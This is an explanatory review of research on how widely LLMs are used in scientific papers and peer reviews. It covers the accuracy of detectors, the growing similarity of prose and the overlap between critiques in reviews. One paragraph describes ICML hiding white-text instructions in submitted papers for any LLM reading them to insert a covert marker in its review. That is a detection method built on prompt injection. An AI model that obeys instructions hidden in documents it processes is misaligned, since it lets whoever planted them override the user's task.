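A classifier labels each text as human-written or LLM-written. Its developer trains a neural network to distinguish human documents from LLM-written counterparts, then sets a threshold. Text that scores above the threshold is LLM-flagged, which is evidence of LLM use but not proof. Some newer classifiers also estimate how much an LLM contributed. EditLens, from the detection company Pangram, sorts texts into five classes: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, moderately AI-edited, heavily AI-edited and fully AI-generated.

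Classifiers, unlike the two word-based methods, can be applied to a single review or paper. The word "crucial" in one abstract may only reflect its author's taste, and Kobak and colleagues state that their analysis cannot identify individual abstracts written with LLMs.

### Estimates for papers

The table gives the newest estimates first.

| Texts | Period | Estimated LLM use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
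| Astronomy papers | First half of 2026 | 87% of papers | Saad and Ting |
| Biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% of papers | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% of abstracts | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Astronomy papers | 2025 | 54% of papers | Saad and Ting |
| Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% of sentences | Liang and colleagues |
| Mathematics abstracts | September 2024 | 7.7% of sentences | Liang and colleagues |
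| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% of abstracts | Kobak and colleagues |

The older figures look low partly because LLM use was lower and partly because they measure something different. For 2024 biomedical abstracts, Holzwarth and colleagues' newer method gives an estimate of 31%, more than twice Kobak and colleagues' lower bound, although the two collections of papers also differ. For full biomedical papers, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 19% in 2023 and 52% in 2024.

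The 89% figure may be too high, because the estimator can be affected by the length of papers. Saad and Ting ran it on their astronomy papers with ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "redshift", that LLMs have no tendency to add. The estimate should have been near zero, but it was 51%. The median astronomy paper had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. Biomedical papers may or may not have the same problem, but Holzwarth and colleagues also analysed random 255-word passages, which removes the effect of length. In December 2025 their estimate was 68% for passages from Discussion sections and 32% for passages from Methods sections. The 68% figure is therefore safer than 89%, though it is probably too low for whole papers because it is based on one short passage from each.

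The astronomy estimate for 2025 depends on how often authors would use the telltale words if LLMs did not exist. Saad and Ting get 54% if the words' slow rise from before 2020 continued, and 80% if it stopped. Every combination of assumptions they tried gave at least 36%. Their 87% for 2026 is less certain. The telltale words were about two and a half times as common as before in both years, so the increase comes from the model's estimate that each assisted paper now contains fewer of them. Surveys also show widespread use. Holzwarth and colleagues cite one by the publisher Wiley from mid-2025, in which over 70% of respondents used LLMs for help with writing.

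Use also varies a lot by country. For biomedical papers from 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate LLM use at 85% in South Korea, 82% in China and 28% in the United Kingdom. Their estimate is 37% across countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% across all others, which fits the idea that many authors use LLMs to fix their English.

None of these percentages measures the share of scientific prose that LLMs wrote. An astronomer who had an LLM correct the grammar of one section counts the same as one who had it draft the whole paper. Heavy use seems much rarer. Pangram ran its classifier on segments of each paper submitted to ICLR 2026. It flagged over half the text as LLM-written in 9% of submissions and classified 61% as mostly human-written.

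### Estimates for reviews

Pangram also screened ICLR's reviews, which the conference publishes. EditLens labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). The post gives the total as 70,000, presumably rounded down, since 15,899 is 21% of nearly 76,000.

Pangram sells the detector, so it benefits from showing that the problem is large and that its product is accurate. It ran a useful control on reviews from ICLR 2022, which were written before ChatGPT existed. EditLens labelled none of them fully AI-generated, about 1 in 10,000 heavily AI-edited and about 1 in 1,000 lightly AI-edited. The detector therefore rarely mistakes unaided human writing for an LLM's, but this control doesn't test how it handles human reviews polished by an LLM.

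Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, got similar results with their own detector. They trained it on reviews from 2021 and LLM-written imitations, then applied it unchanged to reviews from later years at ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications*.

| Year | ICLR reviews flagged | *Nature Communications* reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0% |
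| 2023 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 12.3% |

ICLR's reviewers write in the autumn before the conference, so the zero for 2023 comes from reviews written just before ChatGPT's release. The 20% for 2025 and Pangram's 21% for 2026 therefore come from different rounds of reviewing, and their closeness shouldn't be given much weight. The journal's 12.3% is 50 reviews out of 406, and sampling error alone leaves a range of about 9% to 16%. Still, it is one of the few figures from outside computer science, and it suggests that journals are following the machine learning conferences with a lag. Shen and Wang produced the imitations with one LLM and one prompt, so their detector may miss reviews from other models.

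The earliest measurements covered reviews from 2023. Liang, Izzo and colleagues estimated that LLMs had substantially modified 10.6% of review sentences at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language technology. They found no sign of LLM use in reviews for the Nature family of journals. At the conferences, estimated use was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in those by reviewers who reported low confidence or never answered the authors' replies.

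### What the detectors get wrong

Many conferences let reviewers use an LLM to polish their prose but not to do the reviewing. A detector can enforce such a rule only if it can distinguish polished reviews from generated ones. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They took 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had LLMs polish them, expand key points from them into full reviews, or write new reviews from the paper alone.

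| Kind of review | Pangram's detector labels "AI" | Rival detector GPTZero labels "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human, unaided | 0% | 1% |
| Human, polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written by an LLM from the paper | 98.3% | 95.8% |

Saha and colleagues warn that the 21% for ICLR may therefore be too high. Pangram flags 3.1% of LLM-polished reviews as generated, so by a rough calculation, even if every ICLR review that an LLM did not write had been polished by one, the true share of generated reviews would be about 19%. But the 3.1% comes from careful prompts that told the LLM to preserve the content. Reviews are flagged significantly more often when reviewers leave out that instruction or upload the paper along with their draft. If the rate were 10%, the true share could be as low as 12%. Polishing could therefore account for a good part of the 21%, but probably not most of it.

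A newer detector, introduced in *SnapJudge* (2026), reads an image of the page but still often labels polished human reviews as AI. The polishing itself may be part of the reason. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had LLMs revise 86 student essays from 2021 and found that even when asked only to fix grammar, the LLMs changed the essays' meaning and moved them in a common direction. If polishing makes human text more like an LLM's, no detector that looks only at the finished text will reliably separate the two.

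Detectors also mistake LLM-written reviews for human ones. When an LLM wrote reviews and then paraphrased them to evade detection, Pangram labelled about 7% of them as human and GPTZero about 13%. The best free detector that Saha and colleagues tried caught only 70% of LLM-written reviews that had not been paraphrased.

Word counts also become less reliable when authors learn which words are associated with LLMs and avoid them. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026), use of "delve" rose by 1,500% across six scholarly databases. In astronomy, it peaked in 2024, after the word became widely known as a sign of ChatGPT, and has since fallen back towards its old level. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a whole set of such words at CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction (*How Did Writing Change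 At CHI?*, 2026). Saad and Ting estimate that LLM-assisted astronomy papers used telltale words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times in 2026. Counting the same words each year would therefore wrongly suggest that scientists are giving up LLMs. People who read a lot of LLM prose may also pick up its vocabulary, which would make their unaided papers look assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues consider both effects and say they don't know which is stronger.

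Language background can distort the results in two ways. Liang, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors were biased against language learners, falsely flagging their work. Saha and colleagues found that reviews translated by an LLM had false positive rates similar to those of polished ones, so a reviewer who writes in Korean and has an LLM translate the review into English runs a risk of being falsely flagged that a native speaker doesn't. Word counts, by contrast, may miss LLM-assisted papers by native speakers. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting an LLM's odd word choices, so some of the gap in estimated LLM use between South Korea and the United Kingdom could reflect differences in editing skill.

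### From population shares to individual cases

A detector with a 3% error rate can estimate the share of generated reviews at a whole conference fairly well, but a flag can still be weak evidence against an individual reviewer. Suppose that, of 1,000 reviewers, 500 use an LLM to polish their reviews, which the rules allow, and 200 submit generated ones. At the rates for Pangram in the table, the detector flags about 197 generated reviews and 15 or 16 polished ones. The estimated share of generated reviews is 21%, close to the true 20%, and about 7% of the flagged reviewers followed the rules. If only 20 reviewers submit generated reviews, the detector flags all or nearly all of them and the same 15 or 16 polished reviews, so about 44% of the flagged reviewers followed the rules.

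ICLR took account of this in late 2025 by using detectors only to choose which papers and reviews its area chairs should look at. It promised to act only on concrete evidence, such as references to papers that do not exist. The organizers of the position paper track at NeurIPS 2026, another large machine learning conference, relied more heavily on detection. As Saha and colleagues recount, they rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, because Pangram had flagged a large share of each paper's text, although they also checked authors' declarations of AI use. A detector's errors on the many passages of a full paper may be related, because one author wrote them all and a style that causes an error in one passage may cause errors throughout. If the errors were independent, a paper only polished with AI would almost never have half its passages flagged.

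In 2026, ICML tried a detection method that does not depend on writing style. It hid instructions in white text in the submitted papers for any LLM that read the file to put a covert marker in its review. The chance that a human reviewer would produce the marker by accident can be calculated and kept very small. But the method catches only reviewers who give an LLM the file, and only if the LLM follows the hidden instructions.

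The evidence is good enough to say that most recent papers in biomedicine, and probably in astronomy, contain some LLM-assisted prose, and that LLMs wrote a substantial minority of the reviews at ICLR. The evidence on where the ideas came from is much weaker. In the test by Saha and colleagues, an LLM had expanded some reviews from about 160 words of a human reviewer's own points to nearly 680. Every criticism in such a review could be the reviewer's, even though the LLM supplied almost all the wording. None of these methods can detect when a scientist takes a hypothesis from a chatbot but writes the paper unaided.

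## Has scientific prose become more alike, and does that reach the ideas?

To find out whether papers have become more alike, researchers have to compare them with one another. Widespread LLM use is not enough evidence, because authors can all use LLMs and still write differently. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared about 26,000 full papers from 2015 to 2025 in eight fields, ranging from astrophysics to psychology. In 2015–2020, an average of 0.43% of a paper's text closely resembled work from the preceding five years. By 2025 the figure was 1.34%, about three times as high.

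In a 6,000-word paper, 1.34% is about 80 words, but only a quarter of the 2025 papers contained any passages like this. In those papers, they made up roughly 5% of the text, a share that had changed little since 2015. The overall average rose because more papers contained such passages.

### Measuring resemblance to recent work

Doron-Arad and Mossel cut each paper into 160-word passages and computed an embedding for each one. They counted two passages as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.84 and they shared at least six topic-specific words but no run of five words. They excluded pairs of papers that shared an author. These rules select passages with similar content in different sentences and leave out direct copying.

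For each field and year, the study compared 300 papers with 3,000 earlier ones, 600 from each of the five preceding years. It kept the pool of earlier papers the same size because the scientific literature doubles about every 17 years, and a passage is more likely to have a match in a larger pool. If a paper has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any given earlier paper, doubling the pool from 3,000 to 6,000 raises its chance of at least one match from 26% to 45%, even if nobody writes differently.

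The papers were the top search results in CORE, a large open-access database, rather than a random sample, so a change in what CORE holds or how it ranks papers could look like a change in science. The rise persisted when Doron-Arad and Mossel adjusted for paper length, publisher and search rank. They also repeated the study for machine learning, climate change and psychology in a second database, Europe PMC, with fewer than 2% of the papers appearing in both samples. The resembling share again rose, from 1.56% to 2.97%, but it started more than three times as high as in CORE. The 1.34% is therefore a poor guide to how repetitive science is, and only the change over time is informative.

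Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so shared polish could produce some of the extra matches. Doron-Arad and Mossel checked for this in bioinformatics by comparing random pairs of passages. Pairs above the 0.84 threshold stayed about as rare as before, which suggests that the passages had not all moved closer together. This does not fully rule out an effect of polish, because most random pairs score far below the threshold. If polishing raised every similarity slightly, it might turn a pair at 0.82 into a match but not a pair at 0.30.

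### A change that began before ChatGPT

The rise began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Doron-Arad and Mossel fitted a flat line followed by a steady increase, and the fit was best when the increase started in 2021. Only 720 of the 39.9 million possible orders of the eleven years fitted this pattern as well as the real order, and they differed from it only in the order of the flat years, 2015 to 2020.

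ChatGPT therefore cannot have started the rise, though it may have accelerated it. The largest increase came as researchers were adopting LLMs, and Doron-Arad and Mossel consider LLMs a plausible contributor. They also suggest that online access leads researchers to the same papers and that disciplines reward familiar framing, but their study does not establish a cause.

Traces of authors' native languages also began to fade before LLMs. Japanese, Korean and Chinese have no articles, for example, and authors who grew up speaking them tend to use "the" and "a" less often in English. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained two classifiers to identify an author's native language from an abstract, choosing from eight options that included American and British English. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They tested the classifiers on 400 abstracts about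 language technology from each of three periods.

| Abstracts published | Correct, classifier built on Qwen3 | Correct, classifier built on Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 2016–2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% |

The larger drop came after 2016, when Google released a much more fluent kind of machine translation. The later drop is small enough that it could be due to chance, though with 400 abstracts per period the test could easily miss a real decline of a few points. The changes varied by language. Between the earliest and latest periods, the share of abstracts the Qwen3 classifier identified correctly fell from 72% to 30% for Japanese authors, but only from 92% to 86% for Chinese authors. Utami and Sasano speculate that Chinese researchers use different, domestic LLMs. They inferred native languages from names and affiliations, so some labels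 may be wrong.

LLMs can remove these traces much faster than the traces have disappeared in practice. When Utami and Sasano had GPT-4o rewrite the abstracts from before 2016, the Qwen3 classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 48%. They treat this drop as an upper limit, since not all authors have an LLM rewrite the whole abstract.

### Variety within a paper and between papers

In the longest record, prose does not seem to have become more alike. Kosch and colleagues analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from the CHI conference between 1982 and 2026 and concluded that the prose did not homogenize. Vocabulary was 18.9% more varied in 2024–2026 than in 2021–2023 on one standard measure, and sentence lengths varied as much as before.

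But both results describe variety within a paper. If every author began using the same larger vocabulary, each paper would become more varied while the papers became more alike. Kosch and colleagues also tested similarity between papers more directly, by measuring the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of 25 papers from the same year. This share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% for about a decade, rose to 0.42–0.45% in 2021–2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The increase began three conferences before authors could have used ChatGPT and disappeared in 2026, when they probably used LLMs most. CHI also dropped its page limits in 2021, which may have changed how people wrote.

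Such small changes are easy to mismeasure. In an earlier version of their phrase count, Kosch and colleagues appeared to find a decline in shared phrasing, but they then discovered that the count included the publisher's copyright notice.

CHI authors did change their style in similar ways. A classifier using only function words, such as "of" and "across", could distinguish papers published in 2024–2026 from those published in 2021–2023 about 86% of the time. The same method did little better than chance when Kosch and colleagues split the papers at 2014. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, also found shared changes across 638,937 preprint abstracts, including longer words and less variation in sentence structure within an abstract. They do not attribute these changes to LLMs. Their method assumes a break in November 2022, so it cannot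 show whether the changes began earlier.

A common shift is different from convergence. In the mathematical model by Thejaswi and colleagues, an author $i$ with preferred style $r_i$ uses an LLM with style $q$ and settles on a mixture of the two, $p_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda q$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull to conform. The difference between two authors is then

$$p_i - p_j = (1-\lambda)(r_i - r_j).$$

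At $\lambda = 0.3$, every difference shrinks to 70% of its original size. If all authors had instead made the same change to their styles, their differences would be as large as before, but a classifier could still tell old papers from new ones. The CHI classifier therefore doesn't show whether authors' styles have become more alike.

### Papers closer to the centre of their topics

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, used a classifier to identify LLM-assisted papers among 69,209 papers in health informatics. Compared with other papers from both before and after ChatGPT, the LLM-assisted papers each covered fewer topics, and their titles and abstracts were closer to the centre of those topics in embedding space.

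Feng and colleagues offer two interpretations. LLMs may help authors place their work clearly within an established area, which makes it easier to find and assess, or they may reduce the variety of expression and blur the differences between papers. The researchers add that a paper near the centre of its topic can still contain a new method or result.

Scientific prose may have become more alike without the research itself doing so. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that when an LLM rewrote 60 papers, their abstracts and introductions became 6.5% more similar to one another, although the underlying studies had not changed.

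*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) split computer science abstracts into two halves by how similar each was to the abstract most like it. In September 2024, LLMs had modified an estimated 23.0% of sentences in the more similar half and 18.7% in the other half. LLMs may have made those abstracts more similar, or researchers in crowded areas, where papers resemble each other anyway, may use LLMs more.

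LLM use does not seem to narrow what papers cite. Feng and colleagues found that LLM-assisted papers cited more work, from a wider range of topics. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that researchers who adopted LLMs became 11.9% more likely to cite books and cited somewhat newer work, with no shift towards famous papers. Researchers can add references without drawing on the ideas in them, so this is weak evidence of broader thinking. But it does show that an author's abstract can become more conventional while their citations become less so.

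### When editing changes the content

Similar wording matters more if the tool that produces it also changes what people claim. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment with 86 student essays on self-driving cars, one student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, turned this tentative objection into a firm statement about implementation by removing "perhaps" and adding that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

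Students who revised their own essays made smaller changes than three LLMs from different companies did, and the students' changes went in varied directions. The LLMs' changes moved the essays towards support for the cars. Even when asked for minimal edits, the LLMs cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, which removed much of the students' personal experience.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to an LLM. The 27 who relied on it heavily were 69% more likely to write a neutral essay than the 45 without access. The other 28, who used it lightly or not at all, wrote essays much like those of the group without access. But participants chose how much to use the LLM, so people with no firm opinion may have relied on it more.

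These were short opinion pieces by people who were not writing up research. Scientists can check an edited claim against their data and with co-authors, but they can still easily overlook a missing "perhaps". If LLMs were causing a general loss of caution in papers, words such as "may" and "suggest" should have become rarer across science, but there is no sign of that so far. Hubarava and Ineichen found a downward change in the trend for such words after November 2022 in AI, statistics and quantitative biology, but an upward one in medicine. At CHI, their use barely changed.

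Peer reviews offer evidence from scientists' own work. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram's detector labelled LLM-generated with about 9,000 it labelled human. They chose papers that had one review of each kind, so differences between papers cannot explain the results. They then used GPT-4o to sort the strengths and weaknesses in each review by subject.

The LLM-generated reviews were 136% more likely than the human reviews to discuss reproducibility and 84% more likely to discuss whether a method scales up. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticize a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to discuss its relevance. The LLM-generated reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. The study's abstract describes this gap as a full point, but the averages differ by only 0.30.

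Some of the difference may come from the reviewers, since those who have an LLM write their reviews may have cared about different things anyway. Because the criteria differ, one LLM-generated review alongside three human ones could widen the range of criticism a paper receives, but if LLMs wrote all four, clarity and relevance would probably get less attention.

### What second-language authors gain and readers lose

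Conventional English helps people who would otherwise struggle to publish. Kusumegi and colleagues followed authors across 2.1 million preprints up to June 2024 and compared those who began using LLMs with similar authors who did not. LLM use was associated with 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the archive, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% more for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The study does not prove that LLMs caused the gains, since researchers may start using them when they have more to write up.

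In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) compared the prose of 5.65 million articles by authors in non-English-speaking countries with that of American articles from the same field and year. By 2024, articles with signs of LLM use had become 0.4% more similar to the American ones, relative to other articles in the same journals, which is only about a tenth of the typical variation between articles. The effect was strongest for teams from countries whose languages are very different from English, and in lower-impact journals, where authors may have less access to professional editing.

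Filimonovic and colleagues leave open whether this convergence is inclusion or a deeper dependence on one standard. They point out that lower language barriers could bring more people, and so more ideas, into international science. Suppose reviewers have twice rejected a Korean chemist's paper on an unusual hypothesis because they couldn't follow the English. If an LLM helps her get it published, the literature gains a new hypothesis and another paper in standard English, which makes its ideas more diverse and its prose more alike.

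Much of the unusual phrasing that LLMs remove is error, but some of it carries meaning. A beekeeping researcher might write that colonies "dwindled" over the winter, and an LLM might replace this with the more common "collapsed". The sentence would read well, but readers would no longer learn that the bees disappeared gradually, which could point to a different cause. The author is best placed to notice the change, but probably won't if they are unsure how the two English words differ.

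Readers also lose complex prose as a clue to quality. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among preprints without signs of LLM use, those in more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference, but among LLM-assisted preprints, they were less likely to. They warn that editors may rely instead on an author's reputation or institution, which would take away some of what second-language authors have gained.

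### What similar prose can show about ideas

Doron-Arad and Mossel come closest to measuring ideas when they count passages that state the same proposition. An LLM reduced each matched passage to a statement of at most 20 words. A second LLM then compared the statements without seeing the passages, much as Chen and colleagues compared ideas in a common format. Of 9,943 pairs, 614 stated essentially the same proposition. There were 139 such pairs in 2025, compared with an average of 26 a year in 2015–2020.

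This increase still depends on wording, because the LLMs examined only pairs that had already passed the similarity test. Suppose the sampled papers contain 1,000 pairs of passages each year that state the same proposition. If 2.6% of these pairs are worded closely enough to pass the test in an early year and 13.9% are in 2025, the count rises from 26 to 139, even though the papers have the same number of propositions in common.

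A shared proposition may also have little to do with what is new in a paper. To illustrate a shared proposition, Doron-Arad and Mossel wrote two passages explaining how starlight passing through a planet's atmosphere reveals what the atmosphere is made of. This is textbook knowledge, and two papers could include it while reaching opposite conclusions about the same planet. Doron-Arad and Mossel accept that their count does not measure the novelty of a paper's main idea. They also warn against rewarding authors for distinctive text, since authors could easily score well by using odd wording.

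Measuring prose similarity can show that authors have come to write more alike, and it can help find passages that deserve a closer look. But wording and ideas can converge independently. A better test of ideas would restate the main claims of papers from each year in one format and count how many match. The papers would be drawn at random so that pairs aren't chosen for comparison because of similar wording.

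## Do reviewers who use LLMs find fewer different problems?

Two reviews of the same paper are more likely to raise the same problems than they were a few years ago. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used an LLM to put the criticisms from about 510,000 reviews into one format, then counted the matches. At ICLR, critique overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviewers wrote in autumn 2026. LLM use probably accounts for part of the rise, but nobody has measured how much.

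Some overlap between reviews is useful, because an area chair can put more trust in a complaint that two people made independently. But reviewers' criticisms overlapped little even before LLMs. Gusev cites a 1990 study by Fiske and Fogg in which two reviewers of the same paper usually shared no critical point.

### Counting shared problems

Gusev's method uses an LLM, GPT-6 Luna, in two steps. First, the LLM reads each review separately and lists its claims. A claim is a single problem that the authors could settle with one fix or one reply, so praise and neutral remarks do not count. Second, the LLM receives the lists for all the reviews of one paper, without the reviews themselves, and groups the claims that state the same problem.

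Under the strict grouping rules, two reviewers raise the same problem if one objects that the authors tested only small models and the other asks whether the method works on large ones. They raise two different problems if each asks for a comparison with a different rival method.

Critique overlap is then the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list. Suppose one reviewer of a honeybee paper raises four problems: too few hives, no check on the hives' health in autumn, no measurement of insecticide and an unreadable map. A second reviewer raises six, including that twelve hives are too few to support the conclusion. They share one problem, and the shorter list has four, so the overlap is 25%. If the first reviewer had complained only about the number of hives, the overlap would have been 100%, even though the second reviewer found five other problems. Overlap can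 therefore rise just because reviews get shorter. Gusev checked for this by comparing only pairs of reviews with the same two list lengths, and the number of shared problems still rose.

The first step is more reliable than the second. Luna's claims covered 96.7% of the 1,930 criticisms that people had marked in a separate set of reviews, but no human checked the grouping. Three other LLMs repeated both steps on a sample of papers, and each found a rise of 7.9 to 9.6 percentage points at ICLR. Their estimates of the level of overlap varied more, so the rise is better established than the 21.3% figure. Gusev discloses that LLMs wrote all the study's code and text.

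### How much variety ICLR lost

| ICLR conference | Problems per review | Shared by two reviews | New in a third review | Different problems in three reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.0 | 0.48 | 6.16 | 19.7 |
| 2025 | 7.2 | 0.45 | 6.38 | 20.3 |
| 2026 | 7.2 | 0.61 | 6.12 | 19.9 |
| 2027 | 7.3 | 1.10 | 5.46 | 19.0 |

The average number of problems that two reviewers both raised has roughly doubled, from about half a problem to slightly more than one. Even so, most of the problems in a third review are still new. About 75% of them appeared in neither of the other two reviews, compared with 85% a year earlier. Three reviews together contained about one fewer problem than in 2026, a loss of roughly 5%.

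Only the last two rows are strictly comparable, because Gusev collected the 2026 and 2027 reviews while authors and reviewers were still discussing them. The earlier rows use final versions.

Other things also changed between 2026 and 2027. The number of papers in the sample more than doubled, from 19,461 to 40,559, so the conference must have drawn on many new reviewers. The review form also began asking for "critical weaknesses" instead of weaknesses, which might have steered everyone towards the same major faults. But reviewers listed slightly more problems than before, when they should have listed fewer if the new wording had had that effect.

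Neither change can explain increases elsewhere. Overlap among accepted papers at ICML rose from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026, although ICML changed its own form and its LLM policy that year. At NeurIPS, overlap rose from 8.0% in 2024 to 9.1% in 2025. Among journals, overlap in 2026 was above its 2019–2023 average by 5.8 points at F1000 and 2.5 points at PLOS. Overlap at *BMC Medicine* did not rise up to 2025.

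### Comparing reviews of the same paper

Gusev compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, because reviews of a paper with obvious flaws overlap heavily whoever writes them. A detector called MELD flagged the reviews that looked LLM-written or LLM-edited. At ICLR in 2026 and 2027, pairs of flagged reviews overlapped 4.5 points more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper. The gap was 3.0 points in 2024 and 2025, and 5.4 points across the five journal sources.

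One possible explanation is that reviews in the same LLM style are easier to match. To test this, Gusev had Luna rewrite pairs of human reviews of 600 papers from before ChatGPT without changing their content. Polishing the language raised overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting the reviews from an outline raised it by 0.9. Style could therefore account for perhaps a fifth of the 4.5-point gap.

The detector might also give high scores to people who make common complaints, whether or not they use an LLM. To test this, Gusev took reviews from before ChatGPT, for the 2020 to 2023 ICLR conferences, and treated the 45% with the highest scores as if the detector had flagged them. In 2020 these reviews overlapped 3.3 points less than the others, and by 2023 there was almost no difference. A second detector flagged only 17% of the 2027 reviews, compared with MELD's 63%, and gave a gap of 5.4 points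 for 2026 and 2027.

The next table splits all ICLR pairs by how many of the two reviews MELD flagged.

| Flagged reviews in the pair | Share of pairs, 2026 | Share of pairs, 2027 | Overlap, 2026 | Overlap, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| One | 46.6% | 44.6% | 11.9% | 17.9% |
| Two | 21.3% | 40.4% | 14.1% | 27.5% |

Overlap between unflagged reviews rose by 3.7 points, while overlap across all pairs rose by 9.3. Gusev attributes the 5.6-point difference to pairs that include flagged reviews, but this doesn't show that LLM use caused it. A reviewer in a hurry may both use an LLM and stick to obvious complaints, and might have made the same complaints without it. The randomized trial of LLM policies at ICML 2026 could help separate the effect of LLM use from that of being in a hurry, but the public records do not show which policy applied to which review.

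The table also shows that the increase in flagged reviews explains little of the rise. If the overlap for each kind of pair had stayed the same, the 2027 mix of pairs would have raised the average by only 0.6 points from 2026, to 12.6%. Most of the rise came from pairs of flagged reviews becoming much more alike. Newer LLMs may raise the same points more consistently, or reviewers may have moved from using LLMs to polish their own criticisms to asking LLMs for criticisms. MELD cannot distinguish these explanations, because it flags about 40% of human reviews that an LLM has only polished.

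The rise among unflagged reviews is harder to explain. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take their points from an LLM and write them up in their own words, which no text detector could flag.

### One AI reviewer or three

An AI reviewer is an LLM that reads a paper and writes the whole review. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI reviewers, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the human reviewers of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms for correctness, significance and evidence.

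The AI reviewers' criticisms were good when judged one at a time. On an average paper, 60% of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met all three standards, compared with 48% of those from the human reviewer the scientists rated best. The AI reviewers were wrong more often than that human, but their correct points were more often important.

AI reviewers repeated each other more often than human reviewers did. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another and counted how often the two made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. This happened in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3% of pairs from two humans and 5% of pairs from an AI and a human.

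These figures use a different measure from Gusev's, and they exaggerate the contrast because longer reviews score lower even if they are equally repetitive. The AI reviewers could make at most five points and averaged about four, while the humans averaged about nine. Two reviews that make the same four points produce 16 pairs of points, of which 4 match (25%). Two that make the same nine points produce 81 pairs, of which 9 match (11%).

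Kim and colleagues also assembled panels from the 53 papers that had three reviews of each kind, which gives a better comparison.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Made by only one reviewer | Of those, correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

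When an AI replaced one of the three human reviewers, the average paper received about as many good points that only one reviewer had made, and fewer poor ones. When AIs replaced all three, the number of these good points fell by more than half. The five-point limit contributes to this drop, but it does not explain why only 24% of the AI panel's criticisms were made by only one reviewer, against 45% of the human panel's. The humans wrote longer lists, which gave them more chances to repeat one another.

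The single AI did well partly because it made criticisms that human reviewers did not. Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% had not been made by any human reviewer, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. For example, GPT-5.2 read the code behind a physics paper and used it to show that the main formula and the published algorithm did not clearly agree. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes too long.

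A second AI reviewer adds less, even if it comes from another company. The three models in this study had different developers but still made similar criticisms. They also shared some misjudgements, such as treating a field's normal practice as a fault. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, and the specialist replied that authors at CERN are not expected to.

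### When consulting an LLM helps a panel

An LLM can widen or narrow the range of problems a review panel finds, depending on whether reviewers use it in addition to their own reading or instead of it. Suppose a paper has a serious flaw that each human reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing, independently of the others. The LLM has a 50% chance of noticing it and gives every reviewer who asks the same answer.

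| Who looks for the flaw | Chance that the panel finds it |
|---|---|
| Three humans without the LLM | 66% |
| Two humans, with the LLM as third reviewer | 76% |
| Three humans who only pass on what the LLM tells them | 50% |
| Three humans who read the paper and also ask the LLM | 83% |

The last two panels would both have high critique overlap, because all three reviewers would report the flaw whenever the LLM did, but one is the worst panel in the table and the other is the best. So a rise in overlap is not harmful in itself, and the number of different problems a panel finds is more informative.

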